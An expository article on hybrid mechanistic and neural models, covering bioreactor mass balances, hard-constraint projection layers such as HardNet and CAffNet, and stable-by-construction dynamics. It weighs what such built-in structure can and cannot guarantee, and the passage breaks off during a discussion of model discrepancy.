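# Does hard-coded domain structure make learned systems more controllable and verifiable?

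## What it means to build domain structure into a learned system

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes largely from numbers that a computer has adjusted to fit data. Domain structure is knowledge of a field that a designer fixes beforehand and that training cannot change, such as an equation, a conservation law, a physical limit or a named concept. Many engineered systems contain both. A model of a chemical reactor may take the conservation of mass from a textbook and the speed of the reaction from a neural network. Chemical engineers began to build such mixtures in the early 1990s, mainly because experiments were expensive and networks alone needed too many of them. The mixtures also matter to people who worry about controlling learned systems, because a system made partly of readable equations may be easier to predict, prove things about and correct. But the learned part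 may be smaller without being any easier to understand.

### White, black and grey boxes

Engineers call a model white-box when it consists of known equations whose parameters represent physical quantities, such as a growth rate or a heat capacity. A black-box model is learned entirely from data, and its parameters (in a neural network, the connection weights) have no specific meaning. A grey-box or hybrid model combines the two. *A review and perspective on hybrid modeling methodologies* (Schweidtmann, Zhang and von Stosch, 2024) uses "grey-box" as the wider term, because control engineers also apply it to equations supplemented with empirical formulas. *From Hybrid Mechanistic—Data-Driven Modeling Toward Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Samadi and Schuppert, 2026) treats "grey-box" and "hybrid" as synonyms. The difference matters little for questions of control.

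The colours mark points on a scale. *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling* (2026) expresses this scale as a single differential equation, with switches for the known equations and the network. The model is a hybrid when both are on, and a black box when the known equations are off and the network alone supplies the rate of change of every quantity.

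A white-box model needs an expert who understands the mechanism, and for living cells there may be no such expert. A black-box model needs data. GEN's *How hybrid models could accelerate process scaleup* cites a comparison by Harini Narayanan and colleagues in which all the models predicted satisfactorily within the range of their training data, but the data-driven model needed 50 experimental runs to do so and the mechanistic model needed 10. A black-box model also has no built-in physics. *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima* (2026), a study of how data-driven models can fail when engineers use them to optimise a plant, includes a reactor model of this kind. The network isn't built to conserve the mass of each chemical species, so it has to learn conservation approximately from examples.

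Chemical engineers had exact equations for only part of a bioprocess, so the obvious compromise was to keep those equations and train a neural network for the rest. Mass balances hold in every tank, but how fast a microbe eats and divides depends on biology that *Hybrid Neural Network Models of Bioprocesses* (Grosfils, Vande Wouwer and Bogaerts, 2005) describes as badly known in advance. Experiments could not easily fill the gap, since one 250-millilitre run with mammalian cells costs several hundred dollars by Schweidtmann and colleagues' estimate and can take weeks. Engineers also distrusted networks used alone. *Perspectives on the integration between first-principles and data-driven modeling* (Bradley, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists the complaints that networks predict poorly outside the conditions covered by their training data (poor extrapolation), cannot be interpreted, and may break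 physical constraints by an unknown margin.

Hybrid networks for bioprocesses caught on slowly. In *From Shallow to Deep Bioprocess Hybrid Modeling*, Agharafeie, Ramos and colleagues (2023) counted 185 papers on them up to September 2023. The first dates from 1992. The yearly number peaked at 15 in 2004, fell until about 2015, and has risen since.

### The fed-batch bioreactor

That first paper is by Psichogios and Ungar (1992), *A hybrid neural network-first principles approach to process modeling*, and its example has become the standard one. A fed-batch bioreactor is a tank of microbes into which an operator pumps sugar solution. Nothing flows out during the run, so the tank slowly fills. Let $X$ be the concentration of microbes (the biomass), $S$ the concentration of sugar (the substrate), $V$ the volume of liquid, $F$ the rate of feeding and $S_{in}$ the concentration of sugar in the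 feed. The mass balances, in the form that Tipireddy, Perdikaris and colleagues (2019) give in *A comparative study of physics-informed neural network models for learning unknown dynamics*, are

$$\frac{dX}{dt}=\mu X-\frac{F}{V}X,\qquad \frac{dS}{dt}=-k_1\,\mu X+\frac{F}{V}\,(S_{in}-S),\qquad \frac{dV}{dt}=F .$$

Microbes multiply at the rate $\mu$ and the incoming liquid dilutes them. Each unit of new biomass uses up $k_1$ units of sugar, while the feed brings in more. All of this is bookkeeping, and the only thing missing is $\mu$, the specific growth rate, which depends on conditions in the tank in a way that nobody can derive. In the hybrid model a small network takes the state of the tank and returns one number:

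$$\mu=\mathrm{NN}_\theta(X,S,V),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. No instrument measures $\mu$ directly, so there are no correct answers to train on. Psichogios and Ungar got round this by running the balances forward with the network's $\mu$, comparing the resulting concentrations with the measured ones, and using sensitivity equations to carry the error back through the balances to the weights.

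A little algebra shows what the equations secure. Multiply the sugar and biomass balances by the volume, add them in the right proportion, and $\mu$ cancels:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\Big[V\,(S+k_1X)\Big]=F\,S_{in}.$$

The sugar in the tank, plus the sugar that went into making microbes, increases by exactly the amount the operator pumps in. This holds for any setting of the network's weights, including random ones before training. The structure guarantees only this balance. A poorly trained network can return a positive growth rate when the sugar has run out, and the model will then predict a negative sugar concentration even though the balance still holds exactly. A designer who anticipates this problem can prevent it by writing $\mu=S\cdot\mathrm{NN}_\theta(X,S,V)$, with a bounded network, so that growth stops when the sugar runs out.

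Psichogios and Ungar report that the hybrid interpolated and extrapolated much more accurately than a plain network, needed significantly fewer training examples, and was easier to analyse. They also compared it with two conventional ways of estimating an unmeasured quantity. An extended Kalman filter runs a model alongside the process and corrects its estimate with each new measurement, while nonlinear programming searches for the parameter values that best reproduce the measurements. According to Agharafeie and colleagues, both conventional methods did better than the hybrid when a detailed mechanistic model was available, but the hybrid did better when the model was incomplete or unreliable. The learned component was therefore useful as a substitute for missing knowledge. The hybrid also contains a rule for how $\mu$ depends on the state of the tank, so an engineer can use it to predict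 how the process will behave and plan the feeding.

The data in that study were synthetic, which flatters the hybrid somewhat, because in a simulated tank the mass balances are exactly true. The same goes for Tipireddy and colleagues, who returned to the reactor 27 years later. They generated data from the Haldane law,

$$\mu(S)=\frac{\mu^{*}S}{K_m+S+S^2/K_i},$$

in which sugar feeds growth up to a point and then inhibits it. With their constants growth is fastest at $S=1$ and falls to little more than half of that at the concentration of the feed, 3.5. They then trained networks either to supply $\mu$ alone or to replace the right-hand sides of all three equations, and in some tests asked for predictions twice as long as the training data and from different starting concentrations. Networks that supplied only $\mu$ recovered the Haldane curve closely under both of the training methods that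 they tried. Networks that had to learn everything gave slightly wrong sugar levels under one method and failed under the other.

### Serial and parallel hybrids

The model above is a serial hybrid: the network supplies an unknown quantity to known equations. In a parallel hybrid the equations make a complete prediction by themselves and the network adds a correction to their output. For the bioreactor the two arrangements look like this:

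```
Serial     X, S, V ──> network ──> μ ──> mass balances ──> prediction

Parallel   X, S, V ──> mass balances with a textbook μ ──┐


+──> prediction
           X, S, V ──> network ──> correction ───────────┘
```

The textbook $\mu$ might be the Monod law, $\mu_{max}S/(K+S)$, which describes growth that levels off as sugar becomes plentiful. If the balances with this law give $X_M$ and $S_M$, the parallel model predicts

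$$\hat X=X_M+e_X,\qquad \hat S=S_M+e_S,$$

with both corrections $e_X$ and $e_S$ coming from the network. Now the books need not balance. The model's total of sugar and converted sugar is off by $V(e_S+k_1e_X)$, which vanishes only if the network happens to return corrections with $e_S=-k_1e_X$, or if the designer forces it to. A parallel hybrid can thus contain a perfect mass balance and still predict matter out of nothing.

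The serial form also explains where the saving in data comes from. Schweidtmann and colleagues take a system with three inputs and one output, $y$, whose behaviour an engineer can map by testing each input at a high and a low setting: $2^3=8$ experiments. Suppose the engineer knows that the third input acts through the factor $x_3/(x_3+p)$. Then

$$y=\frac{x_3}{x_3+p}\cdot f(x_1,x_2),$$

the network has to learn only $f$, and four experiments will do. The model also predicts reliably at values of $x_3$ that nobody has tried, for as long as the known factor really describes the mechanism. If the factor is wrong, the error biases the model.

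There is more disagreement about whether parallel hybrids extrapolate well. *Navigating industry 4.0 and 5.0* (2024), a review of hybrid modelling in the chemical industries, says they extrapolate safely because the mechanistic part takes over where the data end. Schweidtmann and colleagues expect their extrapolation to be limited, because the network keeps adding corrections beyond the data and nothing ensures those corrections are sensible. The second view seems right unless something fades the corrections out. Early practitioners saw the need for this. Schubert and coauthors, who worked with a real baker's-yeast process, added fuzzy rules to decide under which process conditions the network's output was reliable.

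Many models combine the two arrangements. In *Modeling chemical processes using prior knowledge and neural networks*, Thompson and Kramer (1994) modelled a penicillin fermentation by using a network to correct the output of a simple growth law, then passing the corrected rates through the mass balances. The correction is parallel, but because it comes before the mass balances, the model's predictions still satisfy them exactly.

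### Where the structure can sit

Putting equations in the middle of a model is only one way to build in domain structure. In *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning*, Piccinini, Schulze and colleagues (2026) sort methods by whether the physics enters through the inputs and data, the architecture or the training loss (the score that training tries to minimise), and they note which of these still act after training. Structure can also be built into the model's last layer or the components around the model.

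| Place | In the bioreactor | In force after training? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and data | Convert raw readings into sugar per cell, or pre-train the network on simulated growth curves | The conversion, yes; the simulated curves, no |
| Training loss | Penalise predictions that break the mass balance | No |
| Architecture | Write the balances into the model and let the network supply $\mu$ | Yes |
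| Output layer | Pass predicted concentrations through a function that cannot return a negative number | Yes |
| Outside the model | Cut the feed whenever the predicted sugar passes a limit | Yes, whatever the network returns |

The effect on accuracy of where the structure is built in is less clear than the early papers suggest. *Leveraging Biokinetic Knowledge Priors for Data-Scarce Bioprocess Modeling* (Hur, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these options on 11 real datasets covering seven kinds of bacteria, keeping everything but the final stage of the model the same. It measured accuracy by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the growth curves that the predictions explain. The model with the fullest set of built-in growth equations scored 0.521, a network with the physics in its loss 0.503, and a recurrent network with no built-in biology 0.494. A rigid growth formula with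 a weak neural correction scored 0.090, lower than the 0.157 from predicting the average curve.

Those gaps between the best scores are small. The built-in equations made a larger difference on the difficult datasets. The standard deviation of the scores was 1.20 for a plain feed-forward network, mostly because of a few such datasets, and about 0.21 for the models with built-in equations. Hur and colleagues also found that a generic network matched the fully structured model after it was pre-trained on curves simulated from the growth equations and fine-tuned on real data. That network learned the domain knowledge from examples, and no equation constrained its outputs.

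### Hard and soft constraints

Whether anything stays behind is the difference between a hard and a soft constraint. Write $r_\theta(t)$ for the amount by which the model breaks the sugar account at time $t$, that is, the rate of change of $\hat V(\hat S+k_1\hat X)$ minus $F\,S_{in}$. A hard constraint is a condition that the model satisfies for every input because of how the designer built it:

$$r_\theta(t)=0\quad\text{for all inputs, all } t \text{ and all } \theta .$$

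A soft constraint is a penalty during training, with a weight $\lambda$ that the designer chooses:

$$\min_\theta\;\; L_{data}(\theta)+\lambda\,\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_\theta(t_j)^2 .$$

Physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) are the best-known example of training with a penalty for violating a known law, in their case a differential equation. Such training can accept small violations in exchange for a better fit to the data, and it checks the law only at the $N$ sampled moments. Agharafeie and colleagues warn that a PINN may violate the law when it extrapolates, which is when an engineer would most like to rely on it.

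Some hard constraints are easy to impose. *Navigating industry 4.0 and 5.0* describes a final layer that replaces negative concentrations and pressures with zero, and another that keeps the fractions of a mixture between zero and one. Others make a model non-differentiable, so the usual training methods work less well. All hard constraints require training data that agree with them, so engineers often have to adjust noisy measurements until the masses add up.

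A hard constraint ensures that the model obeys an equation, but the equation describes the tank only as well as the designer understood it. Real microbes burn some sugar just to stay alive, and the balances above have no term for that. A hybrid model built on them will always obey a slightly wrong law, and training will distort the network's estimate of $\mu$ to compensate.

### Three meanings of "better"

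Advocates of built-in structure tend to call the resulting systems more trustworthy, more reliable or safer, but these terms conflate three properties that require different evidence.

Predictability means small errors in new conditions. To measure it, an engineer tests the model on runs unlike the training runs and reports the error. *Hybrid Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Data-Efficient Polymerization Modeling with Incomplete Kinetics* (2026) tests a hybrid model of a plastics reaction this way. The model's root-mean-square error was 0.013 in conversion, the fraction of raw material that has reacted, and a fully data-driven model did substantially worse. Such a test reveals errors only after the fact and only in the conditions that someone thought to try. Samadi and Schuppert propose an earlier warning, which they call belief dispersion. It measures how widely the plausible values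 of the learned quantity spread at a given input. This measure requires a model that returns a range of values, since a network that returns a single number has a dispersion of zero even when that number is wrong.

Verifiability means that someone can prove properties of the system. A proof needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Formal verification then shows that the system meets the specification for every input in a stated range. The natural way to measure verifiability is to list which properties have proofs, over what range, and on what assumptions. For example, the sugar account of the serial hybrid can be proved in three lines of algebra. Samadi and Schuppert's structural violation rate is weaker evidence because it covers only a set of test cases. It is the average share of a model's belief that falls on rule-breaking values in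 those cases, so a rate of zero on a thousand cases doesn't prove that the model will follow the rules on another.

Controllability here means that people can inspect, correct and stop the system. (In control engineering, it also means a mathematical property: whether the available inputs can drive a process to any chosen state.) Measuring it requires tests with people. A test could plant a fault in the growth-rate network and record how many operators find it, how long they take, whether their repair has unintended effects, and whether the feed pump stops when they tell it to. A serial hybrid has a clear advantage in such a test because an operator can plot $\mu$ against $S$, compare the curve with a known growth law and overwrite it where it looks wrong. However, this advantage is inferred from the design, not from test results, and a network with forty inputs is much harder to read than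 a plot of one curve.

A system can have any one of the three without the others. The serial hybrid with random weights has a provable mass balance but makes useless predictions. Hur and colleagues' pre-trained network predicts as well as the structured model, but its design doesn't guarantee any growth law. A black-box controller with a good off switch is easy to stop but may be impossible to understand.

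There are four positions on whether built-in structure makes learned systems more controllable and verifiable. The first is that it provides guarantees that no amount of testing could, because they follow from the equations whatever the network has learned. The second is that it only moves the opacity, because the learned part absorbs every error in the equations and the data may not show what it has absorbed. The third is that scale makes built-in structure unnecessary, because a general network with enough data and computation learns the regularities itself, and hand-written equations mostly hinder it. The fourth is to leave the learned part unchanged and put the structure around it, in monitors and in safety filters that change a controller's action when a model of the process predicts that the action would break a limit.

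## The case that built-in structure gives guarantees

A constraint enforced by construction is built into a model's computation so that no input can produce a forbidden output. Unlike a soft constraint, it doesn't depend on the network's weights; the mass balance in the serial bioreactor model is one example. It therefore still holds if training goes badly, if an engineer retrains the network on new data or swaps it for a different one, or if a saboteur corrupts the training data.

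A safety penalty combines safety and performance into one score, so a gain in one can offset a loss in the other. In *ShardNet*, Chung and Kousik (2026) argue that if a network is safe by construction, training can optimize performance alone.

Some standard network designs already guarantee properties of their outputs. A sigmoid function keeps an output between two bounds, a softmax layer makes a set of shares add up to one, and a network with only non-negative weights and increasing activation functions never lowers its output when an input rises. Recent work extends the idea to constraints that engineers specify.

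### Projection layers

Many physical laws are linear in a model's outputs. Put the outputs in a list $y$ and write the laws as $Ay=b$, with one row of the matrix $A$ for each balance. The network's raw prediction $\hat y$ will usually miss by a little. A projection layer replaces it with the nearest point that satisfies the laws:

$$\min_y\ \tfrac12\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad Ay=b .$$

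To solve this, attach a multiplier $\lambda$ to the constraint and set the derivative with respect to $y$ to zero. That gives $y=\hat y-A^\top\lambda$. Putting this into $Ay=b$ gives $\lambda=(AA^\top)^{-1}(A\hat y-b)$, and therefore

$$y=\hat y-A^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}(A\hat y-b).$$

Multiplying both sides by $A$ turns the right-hand side into $A\hat y-(A\hat y-b)=b$ for any prediction $\hat y$. The constraint therefore holds however well or badly the network was trained. The inverse exists only if the rows of $A$ are independent, meaning that no balance follows from the others.

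In a splitter, a pipe with an inflow of 10 divides into two branches. Nothing accumulates, so $A=(1\;\;1)$ and $b=10$. Suppose the network predicts outflows of 3.2 and 7.1, which add up to 10.3. Here $AA^\top=2$, so the layer subtracts half of the 0.3 surplus from each branch and returns 3.05 and 6.95, which add up to exactly 10.

If the true split is 5 and 5, the corrected answer is still badly wrong. The correction only reduces the squared error from 7.65 to 7.605. When the true answer satisfies the constraint, by Pythagoras's theorem, the squared error of the raw prediction is the squared distance to the constraint plus the squared error along it. The layer removes the first part and leaves the second unchanged. So projecting onto a true law never increases the squared error, but it corrects only errors that violate the law, and a wrong split can still satisfy a mass balance.

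In a real model, the network trains with the projection layer attached, which can help more than a single correction suggests. In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Linear Equality Constraints*, Chen, Flores and Li (2024) trained a network to imitate a simulated reactor that turns benzene and ethylene into ethylbenzene. Within 1,000 passes through the training data, the network with the layer had a lower validation error than a plain network. Its violations of the balances stayed at about $10^{-7}$, roughly the rounding error of single-precision arithmetic.

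A simpler method is to predict only some of the outputs and calculate the rest. For the splitter, the network could predict the first branch and the model could subtract it from 10 to get the second. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) gives a case where this fails but projection still works. If the constraint is $x\,y_1+(x-1)\,y_2=1$, then $y_1$ drops out at $x=0$ and $y_2$ drops out at $x=1$, so neither output can be calculated from the other for all inputs.

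Nonlinear laws are harder because no general formula gives the nearest point on a curve. *PL-KKT-hPINN* (2026) extends the layer to nonlinear equalities with a piecewise-linear projection. Iftakher, Golder and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints*, instead solve the conditions for the nearest point numerically, and report that their network meets the constraints to machine precision in a simulation of a real chemical process. Chung and Kousik object that such iterative methods only approach the constraint to within a tolerance, so violations can still occur. An error in the last decimal place is harmless for a mass balance, but the objection matters more when the solver may stop early, because the guarantee then depends on the solver having converged for that input.

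### Inequalities and expressive power

Safety limits are mostly inequalities, such as a maximum temperature or a minimum distance to an obstacle, and they often depend on the situation. Min and Azizan handle limits of the form $b^l(x)\le A(x)\,y\le b^u(x)$, where $x$ is the input. Their layer is

$$\mathcal P(\hat y)=\hat y+A^{+}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(b^l-A\hat y)-\mathrm{ReLU}(A\hat y-b^u)\big],\qquad A^{+}=A^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}.$$

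ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The first term in the brackets is therefore how far the prediction falls below a lower limit, and the second is how far it exceeds an upper limit. Multiplying by $A$ again shows that every quantity that broke a limit now equals that limit, and every quantity within its limits is unchanged. If the two limits are equal, the formula reduces to the projection for equalities.

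A model can obey a constraint and still be useless, as when it satisfies the rule "stay below one" by always returning zero. A large enough ordinary network can come as close as desired to any continuous function on a bounded region, a property called universal approximation. Min and Azizan prove that networks with their HardNet layer can come as close as desired to any such function that satisfies the constraints, so the layer doesn't otherwise limit what the network can approximate. The theorem assumes that the constraints are feasible for every input, that the rows of $A(x)$ are independent, and that $A(x)$ varies continuously over a closed and bounded set of inputs.

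The idea of the proof is short. Let $f$ be a permitted function and $\hat f$ an ordinary network close to it. The layer leaves $f$ unchanged, since $f$ breaks no limit. The layer also can't stretch distances by more than a fixed factor, so

$$\lVert f-\mathcal P(\hat f)\rVert=\lVert \mathcal P(f)-\mathcal P(\hat f)\rVert\le\big(1+\lVert A^{+}\rVert\,\lVert A\rVert\big)\,\lVert f-\hat f\rVert .$$

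Making $\hat f$ more accurate then makes the constrained network as accurate as anyone likes. The assumptions keep the factor in front finite.

This theorem answers the objection that hard constraints reduce expressive power, but only for functions that satisfy the constraints. If the real process violates them, the network can't learn it, however much data it has. The theorem also shows only that a good network exists, not that training will find it.

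The experiments in *HardNet* suggest that training often does. In one, the networks learned a curve from 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2, with known forbidden regions between −2 and 2. The mean squared error over the wider range was 0.16 for HardNet, 1.85 for a plain network and 2.36 for a network with a penalty. Some of this gain comes from the forbidden regions, which give information about the curve where there are no data, but the penalised network failed to use that information there.

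In a second experiment, the task was to minimise an objective function of 100 variables subject to 50 equalities and 50 inequalities. A conventional solver reached −14.28. An unconstrained network reached a much lower value, −27.43, by violating all 50 equalities. HardNet reached −14.10 with no violations, and took 6.7 milliseconds on the test problems, compared with 1,182 for the solver.

In a third experiment, a simulated wheeled robot had to steer around two obstacles. HardNet's paths had no violations and an average cost of 519, about 8 per cent higher than the 480 for a penalised network that broke the limits slightly. A conventional safe controller, which stays as close as it can to a controller designed without considering the obstacles, had a cost of 948.

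### Dependent and non-convex constraints

HardNet's requirement of independent rows is easy to violate by accident. Suppose an engineer gives the splitter three conditions: the outflows add up to 10, the first is not negative, and the second is not negative. Three rows for two outputs cannot be independent, so $AA^\top$ has no inverse. Software can substitute a more general pseudoinverse, which returns the best compromise between the rows. It changes a raw prediction of −1 and 9 to 0.33 and 9.33. Both outflows are now positive, but they add up to 9.67 instead of 10, which violates the mass balance.

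*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. If the raw prediction breaks a limit, the layer tries each subset that has no more constraints than there are outputs. For each subset, it moves the prediction to a point where those constraints hold exactly. It discards any point that breaks another constraint and returns the remaining point nearest the raw prediction. Zhao and colleagues prove that at least one point always remains if the constraints are feasible. For the splitter, the layer returns 0 and 10. Where a subset doesn't fully determine the point, a second, trainable network chooses the position along the boundary. The layer keeps the universal approximation property.

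They then compared HardNet and CAffNet on a small optimisation task with three equalities and five inequalities for five outputs, which violates HardNet's assumption. HardNet broke 99.98 per cent of the equality constraints, though by small amounts, and CAffNet broke none. HardNet's theorem doesn't cover this case, but the result shows how a guarantee can lapse without warning when an engineer overlooks one of its conditions.

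CAffNet is slower than HardNet, and the number of subsets can grow exponentially with the number of constraints. On 1,000 test inputs, CAffNet took 1.3 seconds and HardNet took under 2 milliseconds. A reduced version of CAffNet that skips most subsets took 0.7 seconds and performed equally well. Both versions were much faster than a conventional solver, which took about 26 seconds.

Zhao and colleagues also tried adding the layer only after training, on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal past three obstacles. The robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached the goal. When the layer was in place during training, the robot avoided the obstacles and came close to the goal. A correction that keeps every output within the constraints can therefore still make a system fail at its task if the network was trained without it.

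All these layers assume that the permitted region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two permitted points is also permitted. Many real regions aren't convex. For example, a vehicle may pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but the average of the two routes hits the obstacle. Chung and Kousik treat such a region as a union of convex pieces. A second network estimates how far the raw output is from each piece, the layer picks the piece with the smallest estimate, and an ordinary projection moves the output into it. Poor estimates can make the output less useful but can't break the guarantee, because the layer never picks an empty piece and the output always ends up inside the piece it picks.

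Chung and Kousik's test system is a double integrator, an object whose acceleration the controller sets, and the object must stay within a safe set of positions and speeds. Since the layer can act only on the controller's output, they used the known equations of motion to calculate which accelerations keep the next state safe. They then trained a network to imitate a simple controller that sometimes leaves the safe set, so no safe network could match it exactly. A network trained without constraints imitated it almost perfectly but was unsafe. A rival method that repairs a network after training made the network safe with an imitation error of 0.8, and ShardNet did so with an error of 0.3.

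In a harder version of the problem, nobody specifies the safe set in advance, so another network has to learn it, and the learned set must itself be verified. An earlier procedure retrained that network on every suspected flaw, including false alarms, and the safe set shrank each time. Chung and Kousik checked each suspected flaw exactly before acting on it and ended with a verified set three times as large. This gain came from their verification method, not from the projection layer.

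They then ran the same kind of controller from 3,000 starting points on each of three learned sets. Every run on the two verified sets was safe, but 0.667 per cent of the runs on the unverified set broke a safety constraint. The projection worked the same way each time, so the failures came from the unverified set. Chung and Kousik have so far applied the method only to low-dimensional examples, and they note that it needs a backup controller for when no safe action exists.

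### Pretrained generative models

The methods so far build the constraint into a network that the engineer trains. Many people instead start from a large generative model that someone else trained, such as a flow-matching model. This kind of model turns random noise into an image or a robot's path in many small steps, and a trained network computes the direction of each step. Several groups now impose hard constraints while such a model runs, without changing its weights.

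Utkarsh, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Constrained Flow Matching*, use nearly the same formula as the splitter. If $h(u)=0$ is the law and $u$ the model's current guess at the finished sample, the correction is

$$u-J^\top(JJ^\top)^{-1}h(u),$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of $h$ and takes the place of $A$. For a curved constraint one correction isn't exact, so they repeat the process along the way and finish with a full projection if any violation remains. On physical simulations that included shock waves, they report no remaining violation and errors up to 99.5 per cent lower than those of competing methods. Cheng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-free generation for hard-constrained systems*, also adapt pretrained models to exact constraints, and Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*,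 do it with a filter that acts during generation. Chemists can build the bookkeeping into the representation itself. MGHPCC's *A new generative AI approach to predicting chemical reactions* (2025) describes a model called FlowER that tracks every electron, so that a predicted reaction neither creates nor loses any.

Forcing each intermediate step to obey the constraint can push the model towards poor samples, because the early steps are mostly noise. *HardFlow* (Li, Alim and Azizan, 2025) constrains only the final sample. Li explains in WebWire's *New method enables AI for safety-critical situations* that only the final output matters, since the user discards the steps that led to it. At each step, the algorithm estimates the finished sample from the unfinished one, looks for a nearby sample that satisfies the constraints and keeps the objective function low, and steers towards it. At the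 last step, the estimate is the finished sample, so the result satisfies the constraints if a permitted sample exists and the solver finds it.

Li and colleagues tested HardFlow on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target around obstacles, some of which were not in the training data.

| Method | Trials without collision (of 50) | Average steps to target in safe trials |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model alone | 6% | 58.7 |
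| Guidance by penalties (better of two) | 18% | 61.7 |
| Projection at every step | 46% | 67.2 |
| Projection in late steps only | 76% | 67 |
| HardFlow | 100% | 52.5 |

This is a large improvement, but the collision rate was measured rather than proved. Fifty trials without a collision are statistically compatible with a true collision rate of nearly 6 per cent. Li and colleagues' proof covers only the planned path. They connect the plan to the arm's actual movement with a motion model fitted to the training data, and the arm will follow the plan only as well as that model describes the arm's movement.

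### Dynamics that are stable by construction

The gap between a model and the thing it describes is clearest in an older construction, which Min and Azizan generalised. Manek and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models*, wanted to learn how a system moves, $\dot x=f(x)$, with a guarantee that the learned system always comes to rest at $x=0$. Their tool is a Lyapunov function $V$, an energy-like quantity that is zero at rest and positive everywhere else. If $V$ keeps falling fast enough, the system must settle. By the chain rule $V$ changes at the rate $\nabla V^\top f$, so the requirement is

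$$\nabla V(x)^\top f(x)\le-\alpha V(x),\qquad \alpha>0 .$$

At any given state this is a single linear inequality on $f$. A network proposes $\hat f$, and a projection layer corrects it:

$$f=\hat f-\nabla V\,\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\nabla V^\top\hat f+\alpha V\big)}{\lVert\nabla V\rVert^2}.$$

Where $\hat f$ already satisfies the inequality, nothing changes. Elsewhere the correction makes $\nabla V^\top f$ equal to $-\alpha V$. In both cases $V(x(t))\le V(x(0))\,e^{-\alpha t}$. If $V$ also lies between $\epsilon\lVert x\rVert^2$ and $M\lVert x\rVert^2$, then

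$$\lVert x(t)\rVert\le\sqrt{M/\epsilon}\;\lVert x(0)\rVert\,e^{-\alpha t/2},$$

and every path shrinks to zero exponentially. Manek and Kolter learn $V$ together with the dynamics. Their main difficulty is that $V$ must have no dip anywhere except at zero, because at the bottom of a dip $\nabla V$ vanishes and the formula divides by zero. They solve it with a network whose output is always a convex function of its input. The guarantee then holds for random weights, and they plot the flow of an untrained model to demonstrate it.

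The method works well when the real system is stable. On a simulated chain of eight pendulums with friction, an ordinary network's error kept growing over a long prediction, while the stable model's error fell towards the end. Friction brings the pendulums to rest, and the model has to come to rest too.

But consider a system that is not stable, $\dot x=x$, in which any disturbance grows. Suppose the network learns it perfectly, so $\hat f(x)=x$, and take $V=x^2$ and $\alpha=1$. The formula gives

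$$f(x)=x-2x\cdot\frac{2x^2+x^2}{4x^2}=-\tfrac12x .$$

Starting from $x=1$, the model predicts a value of 0.37 at time 2, when the real system has reached 7.4. The prediction was perfect before the constraint changed it. The proof of stability is correct, but it applies only to the model.

Extending the guarantee to the real system requires a bound on the model's error. If the true rate of change differs from the model's by at most $\delta$ everywhere in the region of interest, then with $V=x^2$ the real system's $V$ changes at a rate of at most $-\alpha x^2+2\delta|x|$. This is negative when $|x|>2\delta/\alpha$, so a system that stays in the region will settle to within $2\delta/\alpha$ of rest. Bae, Roh and Choi (2025), in *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems*, likewise describe the learned Lyapunov function as a guarantee for a surrogate system close to the true one,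 and their convergence proof for the real system assumes that the learned models are accurate enough. The value of $\delta$ has to come from measurements or physics, because the projection layer doesn't provide it.

Other constructions can also make a model stable, but what they guarantee depends on how they are built. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) describes models that translate the state into new coordinates and then multiply it by a fixed matrix at each time step. Such a model is stable if the matrix is built to always shrink what it multiplies. The construction needs two exactly orthogonal factors, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. A designer can assemble these factors from reflections, which makes the guarantee exact, or encourage orthogonality with a penalty, which provides only a soft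 constraint. Drgoňa and colleagues also warn that port-Hamiltonian networks cannot create energy, but that this alone does not make them settle at a particular resting point.

### What the guarantee covers

In the impact statement of *CAffNet*, Zhao and colleagues write that "these guarantees apply only to the specified constraints and their feasibility assumptions." They add that the method does not ensure that the constraints are complete, the system model is accurate, or conditions in use match those in testing. They warn that overreliance could lead to unsafe behaviour if the designer has left out a hazard, and recommend independent validation and monitoring.

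The splitter illustrates each of these warnings. If neither branch can carry more than 4, no possible pair of outflows adds up to 10, so the layer has no valid output. If a valve on one branch must never exceed 6 and nobody encoded that limit, the layer will allow 6.95. And if the flow meter reads 10 when the true inflow is 9, the constraint itself is wrong. Suppose the true outflows are 4.5 and 4.5 and the network predicts 4.4 and 4.7. The layer will raise the prediction to 4.85 and 5.15, and it will enforce the wrong total on every input for as long as the meter is wrong.

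## The case that structure only moves the opacity

A constraint that enforces a wrong total makes predictions worse, so an engineer who tests the model has a fair chance of noticing. Errors in the equations of a hybrid model can be harder to find. If the learned part is flexible enough, training makes it cancel the error, and the predictions stay good. The equations remain readable, but their parameters may no longer match the physical quantities they are named after. Statisticians who fit computer simulations to measurements have studied this problem for more than two decades, and their simplest example contains no neural network.

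### A machine with a known efficiency

O'Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, describes a machine that turns effort $x$ into work $y$. The engineer's model is $y=\beta x$, where $\beta$ is the efficiency, and the true efficiency is 0.65. The real machine also loses some work to friction, and the loss grows with effort:

$$\zeta(x)=\frac{0.65\,x}{1+0.05\,x}.$$

At low effort, friction has little effect, and the model is almost exactly right. O'Hagan fitted $\beta$ by ordinary regression to simulated data from three ranges of effort. The standard deviation of each estimate is in brackets.

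| Range of effort | 11 observations | 91 observations | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.605 |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.565 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.533 (0.023) | 0.528 (0.007) | 0.529 |

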